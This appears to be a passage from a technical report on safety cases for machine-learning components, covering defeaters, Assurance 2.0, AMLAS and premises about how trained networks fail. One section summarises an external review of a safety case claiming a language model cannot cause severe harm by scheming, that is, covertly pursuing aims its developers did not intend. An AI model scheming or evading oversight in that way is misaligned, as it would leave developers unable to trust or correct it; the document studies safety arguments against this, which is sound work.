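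If the subcase shows that the defeater is right, the defeater is sustained. The team must then change the argument and perhaps the system. After that, the team can mark the defeater as "addressed", which turns the defeater and its subcase into a comment. If the investigation shows that the defeater is wrong, the defeater is refuted and the original argument stands. The team may keep the refuted defeater for later reviewers, who may well have the same doubt.

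A team can also accept a doubt as residual if the risk is small enough, given how likely the problem is and how bad its consequences would be. For example, a system that can survive two faults always has some chance of a third. Bloomfield and Rushby also want teams to watch the total, because ten minor residual doubts of the same sort might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

Most defeaters are exploratory, so they only have to cast doubt on their target, as "The testers filmed only in summer" does for C2. An exact defeater states the negation of a claim or of another defeater. For C2, an exact defeater is "the network misses at least 1 of 1,000 pedestrians".

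### How a doubt spreads

Supporting software called Clarissa/ASCE checks which parts of a case are still in question. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, every claim is true, unsupported or false, and these values pass upwards from the bottom of the argument.

- A claim directly above evidence is true if the evidence is present. The software doesn't judge whether the evidence is any good.
- For a step from one or more claims to another, the parent claim is true if all the subclaims and the side-claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
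- In the step from a measured claim to a useful one, engineers also weigh the evidence. Strong support makes the useful claim true, weak support leaves it unsupported, and strong evidence to the contrary makes it false.
- An exploratory defeater has no effect if its own claim is false. If its claim is true or unsupported, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported.
- An exact defeater gives its target the opposite value. If the defeater is unsupported, so is the target.
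- An assumption is true and a residual doubt is false, because the author has marked them that way.

In May 2024 the software did not yet handle "false". It also treats every reasoning step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box that reviewers tick when they agree, because a defeater can record why someone objects. But the software can't distinguish a step that reviewers examined carefully from one they never read.

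Suppose that traffic records support C5, that C3 and C6 have their own support, and that every claim is true. A reviewer then attaches an exploratory defeater to C5: "the test leaves out winter, when the network misses more pedestrians". The team may later use winter recordings to show whether the reviewer is right.

| Claim | Before the doubt | Doubt raised | Doubt sustained | Doubt refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
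| C4, no misses in the test | true | true | true | true |
| C5, the test represents operation | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| C2, the network's miss rate | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| C3, the brakes | true | true | true | true |
| C6, only two ways to fail | true | true | true | true |
| C1, the car's failure rate | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |

A doubt about which encounters the test covers leaves C2 and C1 unsupported but doesn't affect C3, so the team doesn't need to test the brakes again. The claims have the same values whether the doubt is new or sustained, so the team has to look at the defeater itself to find out whether to investigate further or repair the argument.

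If the doubt is sustained, C5 becomes unsupported rather than false, because an exploratory defeater needn't contradict its target exactly. A false subclaim also doesn't necessarily make its parent false. Suppose longer tests show that the network misses 1.5 of 1,000 pedestrians, which makes C2 false, while the brakes fail in 0.1 of 1,000 encounters. The car then fails to brake in about 1.6 of 1,000 encounters, so C1 is still true. Inferring that C1 is false because C2 is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

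### Doubting a doubt

A team can also aim a defeater at another defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The claim that the light is OK rests on three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A first-level defeater challenges the side-claim because any of the three parts might work now but fail soon. A second-level defeater counters the possibility that the bulb will soon wear out by claiming that it has a long life, and the evidence is that the bulb is an LED.

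The claim that the bulb could wear out is now false. Nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the first-level defeater, the side-claim and the claim that the light is OK are all still unsupported. The exercise has shown that future failures matter, so the next version of the case should deal with them.

Under these rules, eliminating the other two possibilities would not settle the matter, because false subclaims do not make the parent claim false, even when any one of them would be enough to establish it. Bloomfield and colleagues first say that a good argument for a second-level defeater refutes the defeater it attacks, but their detailed rules are stricter. An exploratory second-level defeater only leaves the first one unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the main claim. To clear the claim, the team needs either evidence that directly contradicts the first-level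 defeater or an exact defeater that attacks it directly. In the example, the exact defeater would be a claim that the light will keep working, supported by a positive argument.

### Knowing by thinking and knowing by looking

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the interior steps of an argument, which lead from claims to other claims, as a priori. People believe such a step by "thinking about, and understanding, the system", the claims and the step itself. Steps that bring in evidence are a posteriori, because belief in them rests on observations or measurements. If this division were reliable, an engineer could find everything in a safety case that depends on observation by looking only at the bottom of the diagram, where the evidence enters.

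The step from C2 and C3 to C1 fits the description, since anyone who accepts C6 can check the addition. The step "the test encounters represent operation, so the miss rate carries over" does not fit, although it sits above the evidence and is worded as an inference. Nobody could establish by reasoning alone that a network which finds pedestrians in the recordings will find them equally often on the road.

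A good reply is that once C5 appears as a side-claim, the remaining step is statistical reasoning, which is a priori. C5 now contains the observational part, which the team can support with evidence. Side-claims exist for this purpose, and an author who left C5 out would invite a defeater because the step would not be deductive.

The team still has to support C5. It can show that the recordings match traffic records in season, time of day and weather, but to conclude C5 it must also accept that no other difference between the recordings and the road has much effect on the network. An engineer can explain from the design of the brakes why the colour of a pedestrian's coat doesn't affect them, but she has to test whether it affects the network. She can add another side-claim, that coat colour doesn't matter, and support it with tests, but other conditions will remain untested. At some point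 the argument relies on a general belief about what affects networks of this kind. The author can record that belief as an assumption or a residual doubt, or leave it in the written justification of an interior step, where it counts as a priori under the classification.

An example from Bloomfield and Rushby has the same feature. A teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents and has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that specialists use historical data and statistics to write a separate "theory of driving safety by young men", which would justify the step from these four facts to the conclusion. They keep the theory outside the argument so that the diagram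 stays small, and add side-claims about who wrote and reviewed it. But the step is an interior substitution, and the reason to believe it is a set of accident records. "A priori" here describes the step's place in the argument, and is little guide to how anyone came to believe it.

The label suits the systems that Bloomfield and Rushby mainly have in mind, aircraft flight control and nuclear power, whose developers are supposed to understand almost completely how the system works. An engineer who understands a system that well can settle many interior steps by thinking. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with machine learning in other papers. In their 2022 report, they doubt that anyone can find reasons for such steps afterwards for a system based on machine learning, because it may lack the structure and design that would supply them.

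### True by designation

In Assurance 2.0, an unsupported claim counts as true as soon as the author marks it as an assumption. Suppose the team has no argument for C5. If it leaves C5 as an ordinary claim, C5, C2 and C1 are all unsupported. If it marks C5 as an assumption, all three count as true, although the team has learned nothing new about the car.

Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification for each assumption, and human reviewers are supposed to check that it is adequate. But the justification doesn't affect how values pass up the argument. C1 comes out as true whether the team's reason for C5 is a year of recordings, experience with an older network or a guess. C5 also has the same status as an unrelated assumption, such as that owners will have their brakes serviced every year. A separate calculation of confidence assigns a probability to each assumption, but that number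 doesn't record where the belief came from either. Someone who reads only the result for C1 can't tell that it depends on how a trained network behaves.

The same thing can happen when a reviewer finds an unstated assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby take such gaps seriously and call them "unknown knowns", the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase for things people presuppose without being aware of it. The team can answer the reviewer by adding the missing assumption and, "possibly", evidence for it. If it adds only the assumption, the argument is more transparent because it now states C5, but the objection is gone and C1 is true again without any new observations.

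For the system that can survive only two faults, Bloomfield and Rushby consider two ways to record the concern about a third. The writer of the case can assume that a third fault won't occur, or can attach a defeater to the step for ignoring this possibility and mark the defeater as residual. They prefer the second because it acknowledges the concern more openly. In the pedestrian case, the residual doubt would be that the test encounters may not represent operation. C1 would still be evaluated as true, since a residual doubt counts as false, but the software can list the doubt with an estimate of its severity, which makes it easier to find than an assumption. Neither the "assumption" label nor the "residual" label shows that the doubt concerns a trained network, so someone would have to add that.

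### A brief or a debate

Bloomfield and colleagues want the finished case to be positive. Before it reaches the people who decide whether to approve the system, the team should have refuted every exploratory defeater or accepted it as residual. The software can hide the defeaters so that evaluators see only the main argument. Shankar, a colleague of theirs, summed up this view by calling an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". Bloomfield and colleagues add that some evaluators will want to know which objections the developers considered, and the software can show the defeaters again for them.

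Advocates of eliminative argumentation treat the doubts as the argument, so hiding the defeaters in a confidence map would leave nothing to support the claim. Both eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 use defeaters to guard against looking only for favourable evidence, but they differ on what should remain in the finished safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby say they would rather establish that a system is safe than that it is "not unsafe", but they concede that the difference is smaller than it sounds. Most safety cases contain a step that considers each hazard in a list, and nobody can know that the list is complete. Such a step shows only that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, which is close to the conclusion of an eliminative argument.

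Their software can represent an eliminative argument. For the pedestrian example, the author would attach to C1 the exact defeater "the car fails to brake in 2 or more of 1,000 encounters", list the ways this could happen, and refute each of them. This translation leaves out the doubts that Goodenough and colleagues raise about evidence and inference rules. A doubt such as "the trials were too few" is not the negation of a claim about safety, so in Assurance 2.0 it would be an exploratory defeater and would eventually leave the main argument. Under the propagation rules, "false" also doesn't pass up through a decomposition, so refuting every item on the list still leaves C1 unsupported. The author has to add a positive claim that the car brakes often enough and argue for it, which is the kind of argument Bloomfield and Rushby wanted originally.

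Whether a defeater stays active in the case affects what the team notices when the car's network changes. Suppose winter recordings refuted the doubt about winter, and the makers then replace the network. If the defeater is still active, removing the old recordings makes it unsupported again, and C5, C2 and C1 lose their support too. But Bloomfield and Rushby find it tedious to develop every refutation in full, and they allow a team that is satisfied with the answer to manually mark the defeater as addressed. The software then treats the defeater as a comment, so C5 stays true after the old recordings are removed, and the team has to remember that nobody has tried the new network in winter.

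## What makes a premise specific to machine learning

If a team wants to know what to recheck when its network changes, it has to mark beforehand which claims depend on the network. Some are easy to spot, such as C4, the claim that the network missed no pedestrian in 3,000 test encounters. C5, "The test encounters represent the encounters that the car will have in operation", is harder to spot because it doesn't mention a network and sounds like a statement about recordings and roads.

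A machine-learning premise is a claim that an argument relies on, whose truth depends on how trained networks behave, and which people can know only from observation. The term is not an established one, and neither eliminative argumentation nor Assurance 2.0 treats these claims as a separate class. There are three kinds:

- A measurement is a record of what one trained network did. C4 is a measurement.
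- A transfer assumption carries a measurement over to operation. An example is "the network misses pedestrians as rarely on the road as it did in the recordings".
- A regularity is a general statement about trained networks, such as "a network that finds people in summer clothes usually finds them in winter coats too".

A team that has measured its network only in summer needs a transfer assumption to cover the winter. Without winter recordings, the team can defend that assumption only with a regularity. Engineers learn regularities from experience with other networks, and an engineer who has trained fifty detectors may no longer notice that she is relying on a regularity.

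### Replacing the network

One way to recognise a machine-learning premise is to imagine replacing the network with a component that nobody trained, such as a radar unit that detects people by hand-written rules. If the claim, or whatever takes its place in the argument, would then need new support, the original claim counts as a machine-learning premise. This test does not come from any of the published methods. Imagining a second replacement, with a retrained version of the same network, helps to tell the three kinds apart.

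| Claim | After retraining | With the radar | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 | stands | stands | mathematics |
| A fifth of encounters happen at night | stands | stands | fact about the environment |
| Owners have their brakes serviced every year | stands | stands | assumption about operators |
| The network missed nobody in 3,000 encounters | needs new support | needs new support | measurement |
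| The network does as well on the road as in the recordings | needs new support | needs new support | transfer assumption |
| Networks of this type find people in winter coats | stands | no longer relevant | regularity |

The test is meant for claims at the bottom of an argument. C1 and C2 would also lose their support, but only because they rest on C4 and C5. Some claims that have nothing to do with training also fail the test. "The component uses less than 30 watts" would need new support with the radar, but an engineer can take the figure from the processor's data sheet. So if a claim fails, the author still has to check whether its support comes from observing a trained network.

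Only part of C5 depends on which component is in the car. The recordings match the traffic records whatever the component is. The belief that nothing else matters much would need new support for a radar, which is unaffected by the colour of a coat but might be affected by a metal railing beside the pavement. It is therefore better to split C5 into two claims, C5a about the recordings and C5b about the network.

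*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) contains a medical example that can be divided in the same way. The example is a network that identifies conditions from scans taken in UK hospitals, and the paper requires data from all four models of MRI scanner in use there. The use of four models is a fact about the hospitals, but the requirement also relies on a belief about the network, namely that differences between two scanners of the same model don't matter.

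### The six stages of AMLAS

The same group at the University of York developed this work into AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, rather than for language models. It has six stages, each with a GSN pattern that the team fills in:

1. Scoping: describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements apply to the learned component.
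2. Requirements: turn these into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
3. Data management: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Model learning: train candidate networks and choose one.
5. Verification: test the chosen network on data that its developers have not seen, and prove properties of it where possible.
6. Deployment: install the network in the system, test it there and monitor it.

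Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove images of signs that British roads don't have. The car's camera differs from the one that took the images, but it has comparable performance and the same resolution. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

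All three decisions are reasonable, and each depends on a belief about the network. Traffic keeps right in Germany and left in Britain, so the signs will often appear on the other side of the picture. The team has to believe that neither this nor the change of camera makes much difference to the network, and that synthetic rain prepares it well for real rain.

AMLAS's patterns have places for such beliefs, including claims that the data are relevant to the operating environment, that the test data are sufficient and that the test platform is enough like the one in the car. An author can attach evidence or a defeater to any of these claims. The patterns mark only one statement as an assumption, that the system safety process has identified the component's requirements. These requirements don't depend on the technology, so the assumption would still apply if the radar replaced the network.

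Six machine-learning premises are especially common. The stages of AMLAS show where each premise enters the safety case, though the selection of these six and the wording of the defeaters are not part of AMLAS.

| Premise | Stage of AMLAS | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The test data represent operation | data management, verification | unless the test has too few encounters of a kind that the network often misses |
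| Errors are independent | requirements, verification | unless the misses come in clusters |
| The inputs keep the same distribution | deployment | unless conditions in which the network does badly have become more common |
| Small changes to the input make little difference | requirements, verification | unless a slight change makes the network miss someone it would otherwise find |
| Retraining preserves behaviour | model learning, deployment | unless the new network misses people whom the old one found |
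| Confidence scores track correctness | deployment | unless the network gives high scores when it is wrong |

A team can know where a premise enters without knowing how often it holds. The stop-sign example is only an illustration, and the AMLAS paper contains no measurements of clustered errors, retraining or confidence scores. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective and how to make sure verification evidence stays valid during a system's life.

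### Representative test data

Testers can choose data to find failures or to estimate how often they happen, and data that suit one purpose may be misleading for the other. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging and expect them to over-represent difficult cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, added difficult cases to the test data for two networks, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks in images. Measured performance fell for both networks, which Sahu and Carlan took as a sign that the new data were working as intended.

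This makes a raw test score hard to interpret. Suppose a network misses 10 in 1,000 pedestrians at night in rain but 0.1 in 1,000 at other times. If 5% of real encounters happen at night in rain, it misses about 0.6 in 1,000 overall and C2 is true. In a test where half the encounters are at night in rain, the same network would miss about 5 in 1,000 and appear to fail badly.

The remedy is to weight each condition by how common it is. Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, build this into a reliability model for networks that classify inputs. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell: wᵢ, the probability that an input in operation falls into cell i, and pᵢ, the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall failure rate is

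w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The weights wᵢ describe the environment, and the failure rates pᵢ describe the network. Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions behind the model. One is that the data they use to estimate the weights reflect how people will use the system. Another is that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label.

Even with only two cells, a test that neglects one condition can fail to reveal that a network violates C2. Suppose again that 5% of real encounters happen at night in rain, but only 15 of the 3,000 test encounters did, and the network missed no pedestrians. At 95% confidence, 15 encounters without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 18%, because 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. A network that misses 18% of pedestrians at night in rain and none at other times has an overall miss rate of 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, or 9 in 1,000, which is nine times what C2 allows.

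The usual calculation from the same test gives 1 in 1,000. It is valid only if the network does as well at night in rain as at other times, so that the other 2,985 encounters also count as evidence about rainy nights. The team could also assume something weaker:

| Assumption about rainy nights | Miss rate that the test supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The network does as well as at other times | 1.0 in 1,000 |
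| It misses at most ten times as often | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| None | 9 in 1,000 |

Each row uses the same recordings. Most of the difference between a good result and a useless one comes from a belief about the network that the test hardly checked.

If the testers had filmed 150 of the 3,000 encounters on rainy nights, matching the real share, the last row would also be about 1 in 1,000 and they would need no assumption about rainy nights. If they could draw encounters at random from the car's actual operation, the same would be true of every other condition, including those nobody has thought of. Before the car is on sale, they usually have to choose which conditions to cover. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some may not occur in practice.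 A test with 3,000 encounters averages fewer than two per combination, and even two encounters without a miss rule out only miss rates above 78%.

*CUBICS* (2026) also divides the operating domain into situations, for example by weather and lighting, and gives each component its own assumptions and probabilistic guarantees for each situation. Some of the data can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real vehicle without influencing how it drives. These data come from real traffic, but only from the places where those vehicles go. The team also has to limit the number of situations so that it can collect data for all of them, so it still has to assume that the network behaves much the same throughout each one.

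### Independent errors

The stop-sign car has several chances to detect each sign, because the sign appears in many video frames. One safety requirement is that the detector finds a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Suppose, for illustration, that the car stops safely if it detects the sign in at least one of five frames. If a network's misses in different frames are independent, the chance that it misses a sign in all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But another network could miss 1 sign in 20 in all five frames, perhaps because those signs are dirty, and find the others every time. Both networks detect signs in 95% of frames, so testers have to count misses by sign as well as by frame.

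A designer who adds a second network as a backup faces the same problem. If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person 1 time in 10,000. If the second network misses half the people the first misses, both miss the same person 1 time in 200. Networks trained on the same images may well share such blind spots. The team can run both on the same recordings and count the joint misses, but it needs many recordings if joint misses are rare.

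Dong and colleagues assume that successive inputs are independent of one another, and that the errors in their estimates for different cells are independent too. They make the second assumption mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, and accept that it is hard to justify in practice. Its effect can be large. Suppose that the 1,728 combinations are equally common and that the estimate for each has the same standard error, s. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the standard error of the overall failure rate is s/√1728, or about s/42. If the errors are perfectly correlated, because the same labellers overlooked the same dark figures in every condition, the standard error is s.

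Independence is also a problem for the whole vehicle. According to *CUBICS*, compiling complete statistical evidence for a claim about the entire system is arguably infeasible and prone to modelling errors, so the method uses a separate statistical model for each component. Someone still has to combine the components in the safety case, and may assume independence again when doing so.

### A stable input distribution

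A network's overall miss rate can change even if the network does not. Suppose it misses 0.5 in 1,000 pedestrians by day and 3 in 1,000 at night. When 10% of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 0.75 in 1,000. In a northern winter that share might rise to 40%, which would double the rate to 1.5 in 1,000.

In this example only the weights change, and they are facts about the environment. The machine-learning premise is about the failure rates. It states that the network does equally well in all the conditions that may become more common, or that the team knows how much worse it does. New conditions that are in none of the team's cells can also appear. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes after deployment that can affect a learned component and lead to accidents.

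AMLAS deals with this in its deployment stage, where the team logs its assumptions about the inputs and sets up monitors to detect departures from them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts reports of such drift as operational evidence, which should be recent and traceable to a version of the system. A monitor can measure rain or brightness fairly easily. Detecting misses is much harder, because a missed pedestrian leaves no trace in the network's output, and someone has to find out from another source that a person was there.

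Experience after deployment can also show that the original requirements were incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe a system, now in clinical use, that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. Problems during deployment led its team to re-evaluate the hazard analysis. One new hazard was that the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that only compared inputs with the original test data would not have found this hazard.

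### Small changes to the input

The car will never encounter exactly the same image as in a test, so a test result is useful only if it also applies to similar images. Dong and colleagues rely on results applying to similar images when they estimate a cell's failure rate from evidence about how robust the network is in that cell.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network is locally robust, meaning that changing a given image by less than a certain amount, ε, never alters the network's output. This is a theorem about the parameters of one trained network, so it would need a new proof after retraining and fails the replacement test. It is still not a machine-learning premise, because people can know it without observing how the network behaves.

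The team relies on observation again when it generalises from the images in the proof. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a tool called DeepCert finds how much fog the network can tolerate on the images in the verification set. In an illustrative graph, the network's performance drops below the requirement when the fog level exceeds 0.5. If normal operation involves less fog than that, the team can argue that the network is robust enough. The argument also depends on the claims that the mathematical model of fog resembles real fog and that the network tolerates fog as well on other images as on those in the set. The first claim would need checking even for a camera system with hand-written rules, but the second is a transfer assumption.

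According to the 2025 paper, such proofs don't yet scale to the size of many networks used in industry, and a mathematically small change may not correspond to anything meaningful on the road. For most networks, the team has to rely on tests with altered images.

### Behaviour after retraining

Training involves chance, so retraining on the same data gives a different network. The new network can miss pedestrians at the same rate as the old one but miss different people, so an equal rate does not show that nothing important has changed. Suppose each network misses 10 of 20,000 recorded pedestrians, but they have only 4 of those people in common. The new network then misses 6 people whom the old one found. If all 6 were using wheelchairs, any earlier answer to a doubt about wheelchair users no longer applies.

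The team can find such changes by running both networks on its existing recordings and comparing the results person by person. This takes little effort, but the recordings lose some of their value as evidence if developers keep using them to choose between networks. A network exactly at C2's limit passes the 3,000-encounter test about 5% of the time. If the developers train ten such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For this reason, AMLAS keeps the verification data separate from development, and Picardi and colleagues would not share them with the developers until the final model exists.

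A network can also change without retraining. The hardware in the stop-sign car needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. Paterson and colleagues expect this may reduce performance, so they want the verification tests repeated on the car's own hardware. They also apply the deployment stage to every later update. In effect, they replace the premise that behaviour stays the same with a new measurement. A team that skips the new tests is relying on that premise again and should at least write the premise down.

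### Confidence scores

Many detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each object they report, and designers may make the car slow down when the score is low. This works only if the scores track correctness. Ideally, about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, and so on for other scores.

A network's confidence scores can be correct on average but wrong where they are most needed. Suppose that 5% of all detections with a score of 0.9 occur at night in rain. If the network is right for 52% of those and 92% of the others, it is right for 90% overall. A check on the whole test set would show that the score matches the network's accuracy, but would miss the much lower accuracy on rainy nights. A missed pedestrian may also have no score, since the detector scores only the objects it reports.

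*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) links a network's runtime uncertainty estimates to the conditions in its operating domain, using an object detector for automated valet parking as its example. Checking scores separately for each condition would expose the problem with rainy nights. But the safety argument for the detector still requires data that are correctly labelled, represent the target domain and cover it well enough. If the team has few recordings of rainy nights, it knows little about the miss rate or the scores in those conditions, and a fallback that depends on the scores may fail when the network does.

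### Hard cases

The wording of a claim can determine whether it is specific to machine learning. If a radar with hand-written rules replaced the network, "The labels in the test data are accurate" would still stand, because the testers would use the same labels. But "The network does not make the same mistakes as the labellers" would need new support, because the radar would not have learned from their labels.

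Assumptions about operators can also depend on the network. Suppose the safety case assumes that the driver brakes within two seconds of a warning. Drivers may react more slowly after many false alarms, and the false-alarm rate depends on the network. If retraining doubles that rate, the old measurements of reaction times may no longer apply. The author could split the claim, as with C5, into one about how drivers react at a given false-alarm rate and one about the rate itself.

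Other premises are useful even though they are known to be false. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods", which are idealisations and simplifications that help people understand because they leave out or distort what doesn't matter. Elgin holds that understanding rests on claims that are "true enough" for the purpose. Bloomfield finds such falsehoods in the assumptions of models and in how claims are decomposed, and suggests that side-claims and confidence assessments can justify them.

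The independence of test encounters is a good candidate. In the earlier example of 300 pedestrians filmed ten times each, the team could treat the recordings as independent if this made little difference to the result, but that depends on the network. If a tenth of the network's misses involve people it misses in all ten recordings, and the rest are scattered at random, the 3,000 recordings are equivalent to about 2,730 independent ones. A test with no misses then supports a limit on the miss rate of 1.1 in 1,000 instead of 1.0, a difference many engineers would accept. If the network finds each person either every time or never, the limit is 1 in 100, as before.

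The defeater "the encounters are not independent" would be correct in both cases, so under the rules of Assurance 2.0 it would leave C2 unsupported even when the error is negligible. The author can avoid this by replacing the false claim with one that includes a tolerance, such as "no more than a tenth of the misses involve people whom the network misses every time". The team can test this claim on recordings of the same people, and has to repeat the test after retraining. The original claim looked like a standard statistical assumption, but the new wording shows that it depends on how the network fails.

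## Finding the doubts: engineers, reviewers and language models

A team can test a premise about how its network fails only after someone has noticed that the argument relies on it, and the people who wrote the safety case are badly placed to notice. When they read that the network missed nobody in 3,000 encounters and therefore misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, they supply the missing step from experience without noticing. Colleagues with the same background probably take that step for granted too. An ordinary check doesn't help much, because it tests whether each written claim is supported and so misses unwritten ones.

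A team can search for such gaps by asking its own engineers to argue against the system, bringing in outsiders, working through a list of common doubts, or having a language model suggest some. Some evidence supports each method, but little of it concerns learned components.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

BlackBerry QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and each satisfied the auditors. When it adopted eliminative induction for the 2018 certification, it asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe. As Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company could fix some of them at once. For the others, it made thirteen formal requests to the certification body, admitting a departure from the standard in each and setting out a plan to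 correct it.

One problem concerned static analysis, whose results QNX's programmers have to publish whenever they submit a code change for review. In earlier years, the safety team had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and the programmers and a random audit both indicated that they did. In 2018 the team asked instead whether anyone could think of an occasion when they hadn't followed it. Some programmers then explained that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the author didn't always publish new results with the revised version. This had worried them for some time, but they had thought it too minor to report.

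People in the company already had this knowledge, and they shared it when asked the new question. For the pedestrian test, a team could replace "Do the recordings represent the road?" with "Can you think of someone who might step in front of the car but appears in none of the recordings?" An engineer who once watched a network miss a man under an umbrella might then mention it. But the question would probably not reveal a premise that has never failed in anyone's experience.

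Another of QNX's findings resembles the problem with C5, the claim that the test encounters represent operation. The company tests the core of its operating system by injecting faults. When its engineers questioned this testing, they could not rule out that the injected faults differed from random errors in the field. They concluded that the tests were not truly representative and began to make them more realistic.

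This is one company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. A seventh look at the same product might have found some of the problems whatever method was used. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found every example he describes, but says they had not. He says the engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised, but gives no total, so it's unclear how much work it took to find each real problem.

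### Colleagues and outsiders

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Two analysts labelled the transcripts by topic. All 19 participants had used some form of peer or independent review, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists.

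"Review" covers many different activities. Only 5 participants described reviews in which someone checks whether the premises of each step in the argument support its conclusion. They usually contrasted this with lighter reviews of spelling, notation or style. A light review is very unlikely to find a missing side-claim, because every sentence on the page can be correct without it. One participant felt that the industry trusts peer review too much.

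The participants who used defeaters generally found them valuable, but complained that they didn't know when to stop looking, whereas other safety analyses have criteria for when the work is complete. The most common obstacle to assessing confidence by any method was the extra effort, which 13 of the 19 mentioned. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, and Diemert has published on eliminative argumentation, so the figure of 12 in 19 may be high for the profession as a whole. The interviews are evidence of which methods people use, but not of how well those methods work.

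*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives a detailed example of review by complete outsiders. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claims in it that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then used Assurance 2.0 to go through the argument step by step, and found missing side-claims, undefined terms and unresolved defeaters.

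The reviewers also questioned the general belief, on which the case depends, that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind supported this belief by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. The reviewers found counterexamples in accidents, where nobody needed to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

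Unlike the belief about human oversight, one assumption the reviewers came across is a machine-learning premise, because it concerns how much trained models change from one version to the next. The model card, a public summary of the model, relies on the assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold in one round of tests, models developed before the next round won't reach the dangerous level. The reviewers object that the developer is working to increase some of the tested abilities because they make a product more useful.

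Outsiders have the advantage of not sharing the authors' habits, but they lack the authors' knowledge. These reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, a question an insider could have answered quickly. They spent about four person-months on one case, and nobody knows how many premises they missed.

### Checklists and taxonomies

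A checklist can prompt a reviewer to look for a claim that isn't on the page. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, set out to provide the material for one. They searched twenty years of literature and found few usable examples, because companies rarely publish their safety cases and many published ones contain no defeaters. With their own work on small drones included, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them sorted the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories:

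- logical fallacies
- problems in the operating context, such as faults and human error
- weak or invalid evidence
- missing or faulty requirements
- flaws in the system's structure, such as the lack of a backup
- hostile acts
- uncertainty

Evidence has four subtypes, one of which is "ML/AI". The example is a doubt about whether the wind is within a drone's limits, because a machine-learning model's training data may have left out local wind patterns around tall buildings. Another subtype is data drift, and the text also mentions robustness and variation between models. No example covers a network's clustered errors, changes in its behaviour after retraining, or high confidence scores when it is wrong. A team could add the six common premises listed earlier to the taxonomy, but nobody has tested that list as a checklist.

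Gohar and colleagues recognise that fixed categories may make analysts less inventive, and that a taxonomy drawn from past publications may miss new problems. They tried their taxonomy on one further case, a system that authorises drone flights, and left user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that people find more doubts with the taxonomy than without it.

### Early experiments with language models

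A language model can suggest doubts about hundreds of claims in minutes, and it has no stake in the project. The first experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would find. The design of those experiments is still worth examining, because its weaknesses would remain if someone repeated them with a better model.

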